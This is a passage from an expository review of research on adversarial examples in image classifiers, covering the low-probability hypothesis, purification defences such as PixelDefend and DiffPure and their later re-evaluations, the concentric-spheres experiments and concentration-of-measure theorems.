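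Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect from a network's performance in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require strange properties of the decision boundary. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. The question then becomes why networks make errors in noise that people can see through. Ford and colleagues found those errors hard to remove. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on its noisy training images but 77.5% accurate on noisy test images.

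Single images can deviate far from the formula. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024. If that boundary were also flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would fall beyond it.

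The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality bounds how far a typical noisy image can be from an error, but there is no such theorem for clean images. If a model errs on a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for an error set of any shape, and the distance is greatest when the set is a half-space. A 1% error rate in noise therefore guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 2.33σ.

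The theorem gives no such guarantee for the clean image, x₀. Suppose a model errs on everything more than 57.1σ from x₀ and on nothing nearer. In 3,072 dimensions, it misclassifies about 1% of noisy copies, and the typical noisy copy is less than 2σ from an error, but the clean image is 57.1σ from the nearest error. The close link that Ford and colleagues found for clean images is therefore a property of the networks they tested and isn't mathematically guaranteed. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception. It resisted small attacks without becoming more accurate in noise, probably because the thresholds it learned make its boundary far from flat.

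### Apparent stability

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, used the same geometry to study how a network can withstand large random changes and still fail under tiny, deliberately chosen ones. In their simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the centres of the two balls are only 2ε apart. The classifier places a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Even though the centres are so close, the classifier is very accurate, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre. A typical point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, about ε away from it.

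With n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and points spread evenly through each ball, their bounds give these results:

- The classifier is wrong on at most two points in a million.
- An attack of length 0.1 can fool it on all but at most two points in a million.
- A random change of length up to 0.1 leads to an error at most about three times in 100,000.

They proved similar results for curved boundaries and for many other distributions. The small gap between the classes matters, because in a related model made of two half-balls with no gap between them, random changes produced errors at a substantial rate in any number of dimensions. Testing a network with noise can therefore miss its vulnerability when there is a small safety margin around the data.

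To check this on images, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In most of these tasks, small attacks succeeded on more than 80% of the images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When these changes were the same size as the successful attack, no network misclassified more than 0.3% of its vulnerable test images even once. When they were five times as large, the figure was typically still below 5%.

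These results are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues, who used much larger noise. If the boundary is flat, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the attack to cause errors 1% of the time. Noise only five times as long as the attack should almost never cause an error. Sutton and colleagues instead observed an error rate of a few percent, which suggests that the boundaries curve, or that their attack, which searched along a single gradient direction, overestimated the distance to the nearest error.

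The two teams disagree more about training on noise. Ford and colleagues report that it moderately improves robustness to small attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found that it had little effect on vulnerability and greatly reduced accuracy at high noise levels. They may disagree partly because Sutton and colleagues measured the share of images for which an attack of any length up to 5 could fool the model. That share can stay the same even when the nearest errors move further from the images.

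### The hypothesis as testable premises

To explain why models fail, the hypothesis has to say more than that adversarial examples are rare among natural images. It needs four premises:

1. Nearly all natural images, including new ones, lie in a region that one can identify from the data distribution, by density, typicality or distance from a surface.
2. Adversarial examples lie outside that region, although the clean images they came from lie inside it.
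3. Models fail on them because training provides almost no inputs from outside the region.
4. Inside the region, models make few errors even when an attacker searches for them.

If the first two premises are right, a good model of the data distribution should distinguish attacked images from clean ones. If the third is also right, moving an attacked image back towards more probable images should often restore the correct prediction. Defences such as PixelDefend are based on this idea.

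The fourth premise predicts that attacks confined to the region will mostly fail. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found partial support for this on an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. Keeping the attacks on the data manifold removed 90% of adversarial errors, and most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult. But an experiment with points on two spheres did produce adversarial examples on the manifold.

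Random noise is a problem for the third premise. If natural images lie near a surface of 30 dimensions in a space of 3,072, about 99% of the squared length of a random change is perpendicular to the surface. A noisy image is therefore at least as far from natural images as an adversarial example with a change of the same length, and training on clean images provides no examples of either. Yet the undefended MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues rarely failed on noisy images but always failed under a direct attack of the same size. Leaving the region is not enough to make a model fail, so the hypothesis also needs an explanation of why some directions out of it cause so many more failures than others.

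## Tests with models of the data distribution

The low-probability hypothesis is about the distribution of natural images, which nobody knows exactly. But researchers can train a generative model to approximate it, then check whether attacked images are less probable under that model than clean ones. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) ran the most direct such test in *PixelDefend*. They proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they come from a different distribution than the training images, much as photographs of house numbers would for a network trained on MNIST.

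### How a PixelCNN scores an image

Their generative model was a PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts an image one value at a time, row by row. For each value, it gives a probability to each of the 256 possible levels, based on the values before it. The probability of a CIFAR-10 image is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁)

Because this number is extremely small, researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values. A lower figure means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0 bits per dimension, which corresponds to eight equally likely levels for each value. An increase of 0.1 bits per dimension makes an image about 10⁹² times less probable, because the difference adds up over 3,072 values.

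To judge whether a likelihood is unusual, Song and colleagues ranked each new image among the N training images. If T training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

With 50,000 training images and T = 499, the p-value is 0.01. Images from the training distribution should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly, so the PixelCNN had not merely memorised its training set.

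### Likelihood after five kinds of perturbation

The team perturbed CIFAR-10 test images by up to eight levels in five ways: random noise, FGSM, a version of PGD, and two attacks that look for small changes, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary of a linear approximation to the network, while the Carlini–Wagner attack directly minimises the size of the perturbation. The PixelCNN used no information about the attacks or the classifier, a ResNet.

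| Perturbation | Departure from the training distribution | Accuracy of the ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | Very small | 92% |
| Random noise | Large | 87% |
| FGSM | Large | 15% |
| PGD | Large | 0% |
| DeepFool | Smaller but clear | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Smaller but clear | 0% |

All four attacks made images less probable, as the hypothesis predicts, but the drop in likelihood was a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy. Random noise moved images far from the training distribution but lowered accuracy by only five points, so low density is not sufficient for error. The Carlini–Wagner attack moved images less but reduced accuracy to zero.

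Any generative model will assign low probability to images with added random noise. The noise moves each value by one of 17 equally likely amounts, so, apart from values clipped at black or white, no model can average fewer than log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits per dimension on these images. In the experiment, 9,874 of 10,000 noisy images scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of the clean ones.

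Song and colleagues replied that resistance to noise comes from the built-in tendencies of common networks, not from the data. They illustrated this with a classifier that copies the ResNet when an image scores below 4.5 bits and guesses at random otherwise. They calculated that it would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. The example shows that a classifier can be accurate on natural images and still behave in almost any way in improbable regions, but it doesn't explain why real networks handle noise so much better than attacks.

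The PixelCNN's likelihoods are also only estimates. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* avoided this problem by using artificial images derived from MNIST, for which the researchers could calculate the true density. Adversarial images had low density in this test too, although the digits are much simpler than photographs.

### Purification with PixelDefend

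If improbable images cause the errors, making an image more probable should help. PixelDefend searches for the most probable image near the one it receives:

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

An exact search is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimiser often made images less probable. Song and colleagues instead used a greedy rule. It goes through the image in the PixelCNN's order and replaces each value with the most probable level within ε_defend of the original, given the replacements made so far. For CIFAR-10 they set ε_defend to 16 levels, so a value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

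A small limit may leave the attack in place, while a very large one would turn every image into the same most probable picture. An adaptive version therefore leaves an image unchanged if its likelihood is already above a threshold. The team chose the threshold using attacked images and acknowledged that this version was no longer strictly independent of the attack.

The headline result was an increase in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack tried, with a perturbation budget of eight levels. The two figures come from networks that were trained differently.

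| Network | Without PixelDefend | With PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0% | 46% |
| VGG, ordinary training | 0% | 61% |
| ResNet, trained on FGSM | 0% | 69% (70% with the adaptive version) |
| ResNet, trained on PGD | 32% | not reported |

Purification lowered the ordinary ResNet's clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. It worked best against the attacks that make small changes. Accuracy was about 80% under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, but 46% under FGSM and PGD.

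The attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues also ran PGD on the classifier and purifier together, but the gradients vanished in such a deep computation, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system were hard to find, but invited others to try.

### What the 2018 attack refuted

The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* avoided the vanishing gradients with BPDA, which treats the purifier's derivative as 1. With a budget of 0.031, or about eight levels, it reduced a defended classifier's accuracy to 9%. That classifier had ordinary training, so the 9% should be compared with 46%, not 70%. This comparison is approximate, because the attackers used a more accurate classifier and a newer version of the PixelCNN. They also added PixelDefend to a network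 trained on PGD and found that it was no more robust than the network alone. Neither test used the exact combination that scored 70%.

The result refutes the claim that PixelDefend makes a classifier robust. It also weakens the prediction that moving an image towards higher density will restore the right answer, since the classifier failed on images that had already been moved this way. But it does not contradict the likelihood measurements, because a purifier can fail even if every attacked image is improbable. Purification may also not have raised the images' probability enough, since in Song and colleagues' tests, purified FGSM images were more probable than before but still less probable than clean ones.

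The same 2018 paper reports a more direct problem for the hypothesis, from an attack on Defense-GAN using MNIST. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a nearby output of a generative model. The attackers found generator outputs that closely resembled test images but that the classifier still got wrong. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, because they are already outputs of the generator.

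### Detectors and misleading likelihoods

A system could also use density to reject suspicious images without repairing them. One detector from 2017 estimated density from the distances between an image's features and those of the training images. Song and colleagues acknowledge that Carlini and Wagner bypassed this method and several other detectors that year. An attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and that passes the density test. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" found that another detector, based on an image's distances to its neighbours, missed adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even though the attack ignored the detector.

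Generative models can also give high likelihoods to images unlike those they were trained on. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues found that several kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10, including PixelCNNs, gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's test images. A test that rejects only improbable images would accept these house numbers, although they fit none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

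A PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from earlier ones, so smooth areas are easy to predict and get a high likelihood whatever they show. Random noise makes an image rougher, which lowers its likelihood. Part of the drop that Song and colleagues measured may therefore reflect added roughness, and a smoother attack might not produce it. They also noted that the PixelCNN easily detected changes that lowered likelihood, but not changes that raised it.

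### Purification with diffusion models

Better generative models revived purification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first adds noise to the possibly attacked image xₐ:

x(t) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. A diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, ∇ₓ log pₜ(x), the direction in which the density of noisy natural images rises fastest. An ordinary classifier labels the final image.

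The noise is meant to mask the perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. But this holds for any two distributions, including pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, so it does not guarantee that the evidence for the true class remains. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is smallest with no noise, so it is a reason to use little noise, but it can't show that purification removes the attack.

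The team initially reported that, under AutoAttack, purification's robust accuracy was up to 5.44 percentage points higher than adversarial training's on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. Against attacks that adversarial training had not included, the advantage was as large as 36 points. Purification seemed to solve the problem of held-out threat models, because neither the diffusion model nor the classifier had trained on any attack.

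### Re-evaluations from 2023 to 2026

An attack on DiffPure has to compute gradients through dozens of denoising steps, and storing every step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead approximated the purifier with fewer steps and computed gradients through those steps directly. They also found that PGD, averaged over 20 random draws, was stronger than AutoAttack. The accuracy of GDMP, a similar purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06% under their attack.

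Later teams computed exact gradients with checkpointing, which saves the intermediate images and recalculates each step when the attack needs it. *ADBM* (2024) describes earlier tests as insufficient and combines checkpointing with more PGD steps and more random draws. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in earlier checkpointing code, such as small mismatches between the times used in the forward and backward calculations. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) saved the attacked images and re-tested them separately with many new purifications.

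The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The tests used different samples of a few hundred images, and one used a larger classifier.

| Test | Gradients | How the system decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | One purification | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 purifications | 42.75% |
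| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All 10 purifications must succeed | 17.19% |

The middle three figures are close, given standard errors of two or three points. They put DiffPure near the 45.8% of the PGD-trained network from 2017 and far below the current record for adversarial training. The last figure is much lower mainly because its rule is stricter. Suppose an attacked image fools the system in one purification in ten. A single test will usually count the image as robust, and a majority vote over repeated purifications would almost always classify it correctly. But an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, so which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can try again.

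BPDA, the approximation that broke PixelDefend, works badly against DiffPure. Du and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy under BPDA, compared with 41.76% under PGD with exact gradients. BPDA works best when a purifier returns roughly the image it receives, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the weak result to the large changes that diffusion purifiers make even to clean images.

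Du and colleagues also tested a purifier that follows the hypothesis almost literally. An energy-based model defines the density as p(x) ∝ exp(−U(x)), where a network computes the energy U. The purifier repeatedly moves the image towards higher density and adds a little noise:

x ← x − (η²/2) ∇U(x) + ηz

Here η sets the step size. After 1,500 steps, an ordinary classifier labels the result. This defence had 49.80% accuracy when the attack approximated the gradients and 6.08% when it computed them exactly.

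MimicDiffusion, a newer method, generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues found that the developers' test had missed the gradients passing through the guidance, and measured 25.78% robust accuracy with a majority vote.

Early figures remain in use despite these re-evaluations. For example, the diffusion baseline in the 2026 comparison by Habibi and colleagues is one of DiffPure's first results. Purifiers are also hard to evaluate in newer applications. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on the web pages that AI agents view, with exact gradients and averaging over random draws. Running the attack for more steps lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, so the original attack had stopped too early. At a budget of 128/255, enough to turn a page almost uniformly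 grey, the two purifiers checked still had 30% and 35% accuracy. Unless an agent would do that well on a blank page by chance, the attack was still missing adversarial examples. These checks covered only 20 and 10 pages.

### Smooth attacks and unseen threats

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which noise hides less easily than large changes to single pixels. The attack limits the perceptual distance LPIPS to 0.05, rather than the norm of the change. On CIFAR-10, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. On ImageNet, accuracy was zero for all three classifiers tested.

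Even when combined with an adversarially trained classifier, DiffPure gave almost no protection against this held-out threat model, with 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two other standard diffusion purifiers under the same attack. It also proposes a purifier that its developers found substantially more robust, but given the record of earlier purifiers, that result needs an outside test.

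### Randomness and the learned distribution

Diffusion purifiers keep some robustness to norm-bounded attacks, which could come from moving images back towards the data or from the random noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separated these two explanations by also giving the attacker the random draws. It concluded that the purifiers mostly relied on randomness to evade the most effective attack directions and had little ability to remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that purification rarely restores the original input and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation.

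The learned distribution still matters to some extent. Du and colleagues defended a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on different images. Robust accuracy was 35.48% with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.89% with one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only 7.65% with one trained on food images. Randomness alone would not produce so large a difference. Part of the difference may come from ordinary damage to the images, since the food model also lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

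An ideal diffusion purifier would choose its output x̂ for an input x with probability proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) )

The purifier favours images that are both natural and close to the input. If p were the true distribution, it would return only natural images, so any remaining errors would be on natural images. Real purifiers use a trained network to estimate the score, and that network can also fail on unusual inputs. Kassis and colleagues argue that attacks exploit this weakness by steering the purifier towards images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem shows that an attack with accurate gradients optimises the distribution of purified images, but it doesn't establish how probable those images are in nature. When an attack succeeds, the purifier may have a poor model of the data, or it may have returned a probable image that the classifier gets wrong.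 Only the second contradicts the hypothesis, and telling them apart requires data whose true distribution is known.

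## Adversarial examples in high-probability regions

The low-probability hypothesis predicts that attacks confined to high-probability inputs will mostly fail. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this prediction in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using an artificial dataset whose distribution they knew exactly.

### Two concentric spheres

Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, drawn with equal probability from one of two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. Each sphere is a class. Points are uniformly distributed on each sphere, so no point on a sphere is more probable than any other on it. A perfect classifier only has to compare the input's length with a threshold such as 1.15.

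Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step, which returns it to its own sphere. The attacked point therefore has the same true class and density as the original.

The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. That is more than half the 0.3 gap between the spheres, but moving along a sphere never changes the true class. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples have a very small total probability, but they lie on the data manifold and their density is not low. The attack found no errors below 100 dimensions, and at 100 the average distance was about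 0.7.

A simpler network shows how a model can be this accurate and still have errors near most points. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. For a typical point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500. The sum is then close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker undoes the cancellation by shifting the point towards the coordinates with the largest coefficients.

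These errors are avoidable, since the same network reached a perfect solution when it trained on an unlimited supply of new points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack, after training on a modest number of points. The method uses the distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from points on the inner one.

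### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any model with a small error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. If the model misclassifies a share μ of an n-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

The proof uses the sphere's version of the isoperimetric inequality described earlier. Among all error sets with probability μ, the one farthest on average from a random point on the sphere is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. One coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a cap with probability μ begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, at height zero, so they are about that far from the cap. The formula matches the one for noise, with σ = 1/√n, but applies to the clean inputs.

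In 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10 when the error rate is 1%, and still only about 0.23 when it is one in ten million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the theoretical maximum. On this dataset, a model must therefore make far fewer errors to become much more robust.

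The same limit does not hold for MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that lies beyond a cut across the direction in which MNIST images vary most. The set contains 1% of the images but is an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A cut across a direction with little variation gave a set that contained 0.01% of the images but was an average distance of only 0.084 from them. The distance to the nearest error can therefore depend more on where the errors lie than on how probable they are.

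### Models with the right invariances

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith replied to the spheres result. Rotating a point around the centre never changes its class, but the network has to learn this from examples. A model with this invariance built in would give the same answer everywhere on a sphere, so one training point from each sphere would be enough. It could make errors only off the spheres, where the density is zero.

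Gal and Smith's general theorem has two conditions. The model must be invariant to every transformation that leaves the true class unchanged, and it must become uncertain far from the training inputs and their transformed copies. A continuous model that is certain and correct at one of these inputs stays confident in the same prediction within some small ball around it. The second condition makes the model uncertain outside all such balls. Gal and Smith count only confident errors as adversarial examples, so a model that meets these conditions has none.

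They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show such a model exists. Its conditions also come close to assuming the conclusion. For the spheres, the invariance completely solves the task, but for photographs, nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the class, and a model that isn't invariant to all of them may reject ordinary images. The balls may also be very small, which would let an attacker force the model to abstain with a tiny change to the input.

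Gal and Smith approximated the second condition by sampling many networks that fit the data and averaging their answers. On small digit images, an attack limited to perturbations of size 0.2 changed the label of 32% of images, against 23% for noise of the same size. For a single ordinary network, the figures were 97% and 3%. An approximation that takes less compute and works for larger networks left "holes", regions far from the data where the model was still confident. Gal and Smith make a good case that errors at high density are avoidable in principle. But their argument doesn't show that low density explains the errors of existing networks, since the spheres network had no such invariance and made errors at full density.

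### Attacks along the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for both kinds of adversarial example in images. For one dataset, FONTS, they knew the manifold because they built the generator, which draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates them.

They first attacked ordinary networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. For each attacked image, they then searched for the closest image that the generator could draw of the same letter in the same typeface. This was almost always the original test image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. An approximate test on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, gave the same result. Random changes also leave a low-dimensional surface almost at a right angle, which weakens the angle as evidence.

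To stay on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed the generator's input instead of the pixels:

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

Here z is the code that the generator, dec, turns into an image, ζ is the attacker's change to that code, and η limits the size of the change. For real images, they trained a separate generative model on each class, so that each model's output should keep the true label. The attack succeeded by making meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

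Stutz and colleagues count on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors because the data distribution can itself produce them. Their experiments support this view, since test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless the network had adversarial training. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced test error, especially on FONTS with few training images, but the benefit shrank when the generative model approximated the data poorly.

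The errors on the spheres are generalisation errors in the same sense, yet none appeared among 20 million test points. So even if an adversarial example is a generalisation error, an ordinary test set may not reveal it, and a modest improvement in accuracy may not move it much further away.

### Attacks that leave the manifold

The spheres are 499-dimensional surfaces in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction is perpendicular to the data at each point. Images leave many more such directions. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) used three standard methods to estimate how many dimensions images occupy locally. The estimates ranged from 13 to 38 for MNIST, which has 784 pixel values, and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. The methods disagree about which dataset has more dimensions, but all of them put both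 datasets far below their number of pixel values.

A linear example shows why the gap can matter. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and people judge the class by this coordinate alone. Each of g further coordinates is +1/√g for the first class and −1/√g for the second. The classifier with the widest margin weights each coordinate by its value in the first class, so an input of that class scores 2. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can lower this score by ε(1 + √g). With 100 extra coordinates, an ε of about 0.18 is enough to flip the answer, and with 10,000 it is about 0.02. The classifier is perfectly accurate on natural inputs in both cases.

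Haldar and colleagues proved a similar result for two-layer networks trained to convergence on data in well-separated clusters. As the gap in dimension grows, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed for an off-manifold attack shrinks towards zero, but accuracy on natural inputs does not fall. An earlier theorem by Melamed and colleagues covers data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. In that setting, the vulnerability comes from random initial weights perpendicular to the data, which training does not change. Haldar and colleagues argue that this effect disappears at convergence, while the one they describe remains.

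Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how training might make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. In their account, the decision boundary first moves quickly towards the whole image manifold, a phase they call clinging. Training then bends the boundary into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold because this lets shallow dimples separate the classes. They observed both phases in networks trained on data from a line in two-dimensional space and a plane in three-dimensional space.

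An attacker then has to move an image only a short way off the manifold to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which real images differ. In this model, some directions off the manifold are much more dangerous than others because only one leads straight to the boundary. The low-probability hypothesis left this difference unexplained.

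According to Shamir and colleagues, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. The easiest attack then moves partly along the manifold, which would explain why attacks on robust networks often add recognisable features of another class. But the dimpled manifold model does not explain the errors on the spheres, which an attacker can reach without leaving the manifold.

### Concentration of measure

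The theorem about spheres is a case of a more general effect, concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost all the probability lies within a short distance of any set that contains at least half of it. On a sphere of radius 1, the share of points within a distance ε of such a set is at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With ε = 0.1, this guarantees 62% of the sphere in 100 dimensions and all but about one part in seven million in 3,072.

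Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, applied this to classifiers. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the sphere, it gives other answers on at least half. Nearly every point of the class is then close to a point that gets a different answer, unless most of the class's probability lies in the small region that is not close to any such point.

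They proved a similar theorem for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube. Suppose the density of class c never exceeds U, where a uniform distribution over the cube has a density of 1, and the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different answer, with probability at least

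1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The 2π in the exponent of the published theorem is a misprint. The theorem holds for any classifier, even a perfect one. However, Shafahi and colleagues count any perturbation that changes the classifier's answer as an adversarial example, even if it also changes the true class.

The condition on U is very restrictive. For the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the formula gives 85% if images of the class are uniform noise, but it gives no guarantee once U exceeds about 7. If a class used only half the range of each of its 3,072 values, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The bound would then be useful only for changes longer than 26, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube.

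*On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) weakens the condition so that it must hold only inside one ball. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so if the data inside the ball are not too dense anywhere and the classifier gives a different answer just outside every point on the surface, most of those data are near an error. The distribution can be irregular elsewhere, but the theorem still does not cover a class whose data lie on a thin surface.

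### Data that escape the theorems

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a class must occupy very little space if a robust classifier exists. For data in a ball of radius 1, if a classifier has an error of at most δ under changes of length ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set with volume at most

C · exp(−nε)

C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. Such a class is called "localised". Pal and colleagues call it "concentrated", but this property differs from concentration of measure.

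Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore added a separation condition. If each class lies mostly in its own set and rarely falls within 2ε of another class's set, a robust classifier exists. The theorem does not provide a practical way to find one.

Their example uses the same sphere as Shafahi and colleagues. Points in one class have distances from a fixed point P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The first class has infinite density at P, so the earlier bound is uninformative. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P is already fairly robust. Changes of 0.01 can change the classification of about a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second. In high dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies near the equator, far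 from P, so moving the cut further from P would protect the first class better while barely harming the second.

### Measurements on real images

Whether concentration limits robustness on real images is partly an empirical question. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to estimate the limit for a dataset. The researchers look for a set that contains a given share of the images but has as few others as possible within the perturbation budget. This set represents a model's errors. If even the best such set has many other images nearby, no classifier with that error rate can be very robust.

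For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the first method found a set with 18.1% of images in or near it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found one with only 6.3%. A classifier whose errors were all in that set would have 93.7% robust accuracy, compared with the current record of 75.28%. The paper concludes that concentration is not an important reason existing image classifiers are vulnerable. However, the paper's ideal classifier is defined from the true labels and may be impossible to learn.

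Real classifiers' errors also tend to fall on images whose labels are uncertain. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considered only error sets containing such images. This lowered the estimated limit in every setting tested, so part of the remaining gap may come from images that are hard for models to classify.

Shafahi and colleagues had already separated the effect of the number of dimensions from the effect of the data's spread. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height this way doubles the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier, so the average change per pixel stays the same. Adversarially trained networks followed this scaling, but ordinary networks became easier to fool at higher resolution. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for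 MNIST enlarged to a similar number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images.

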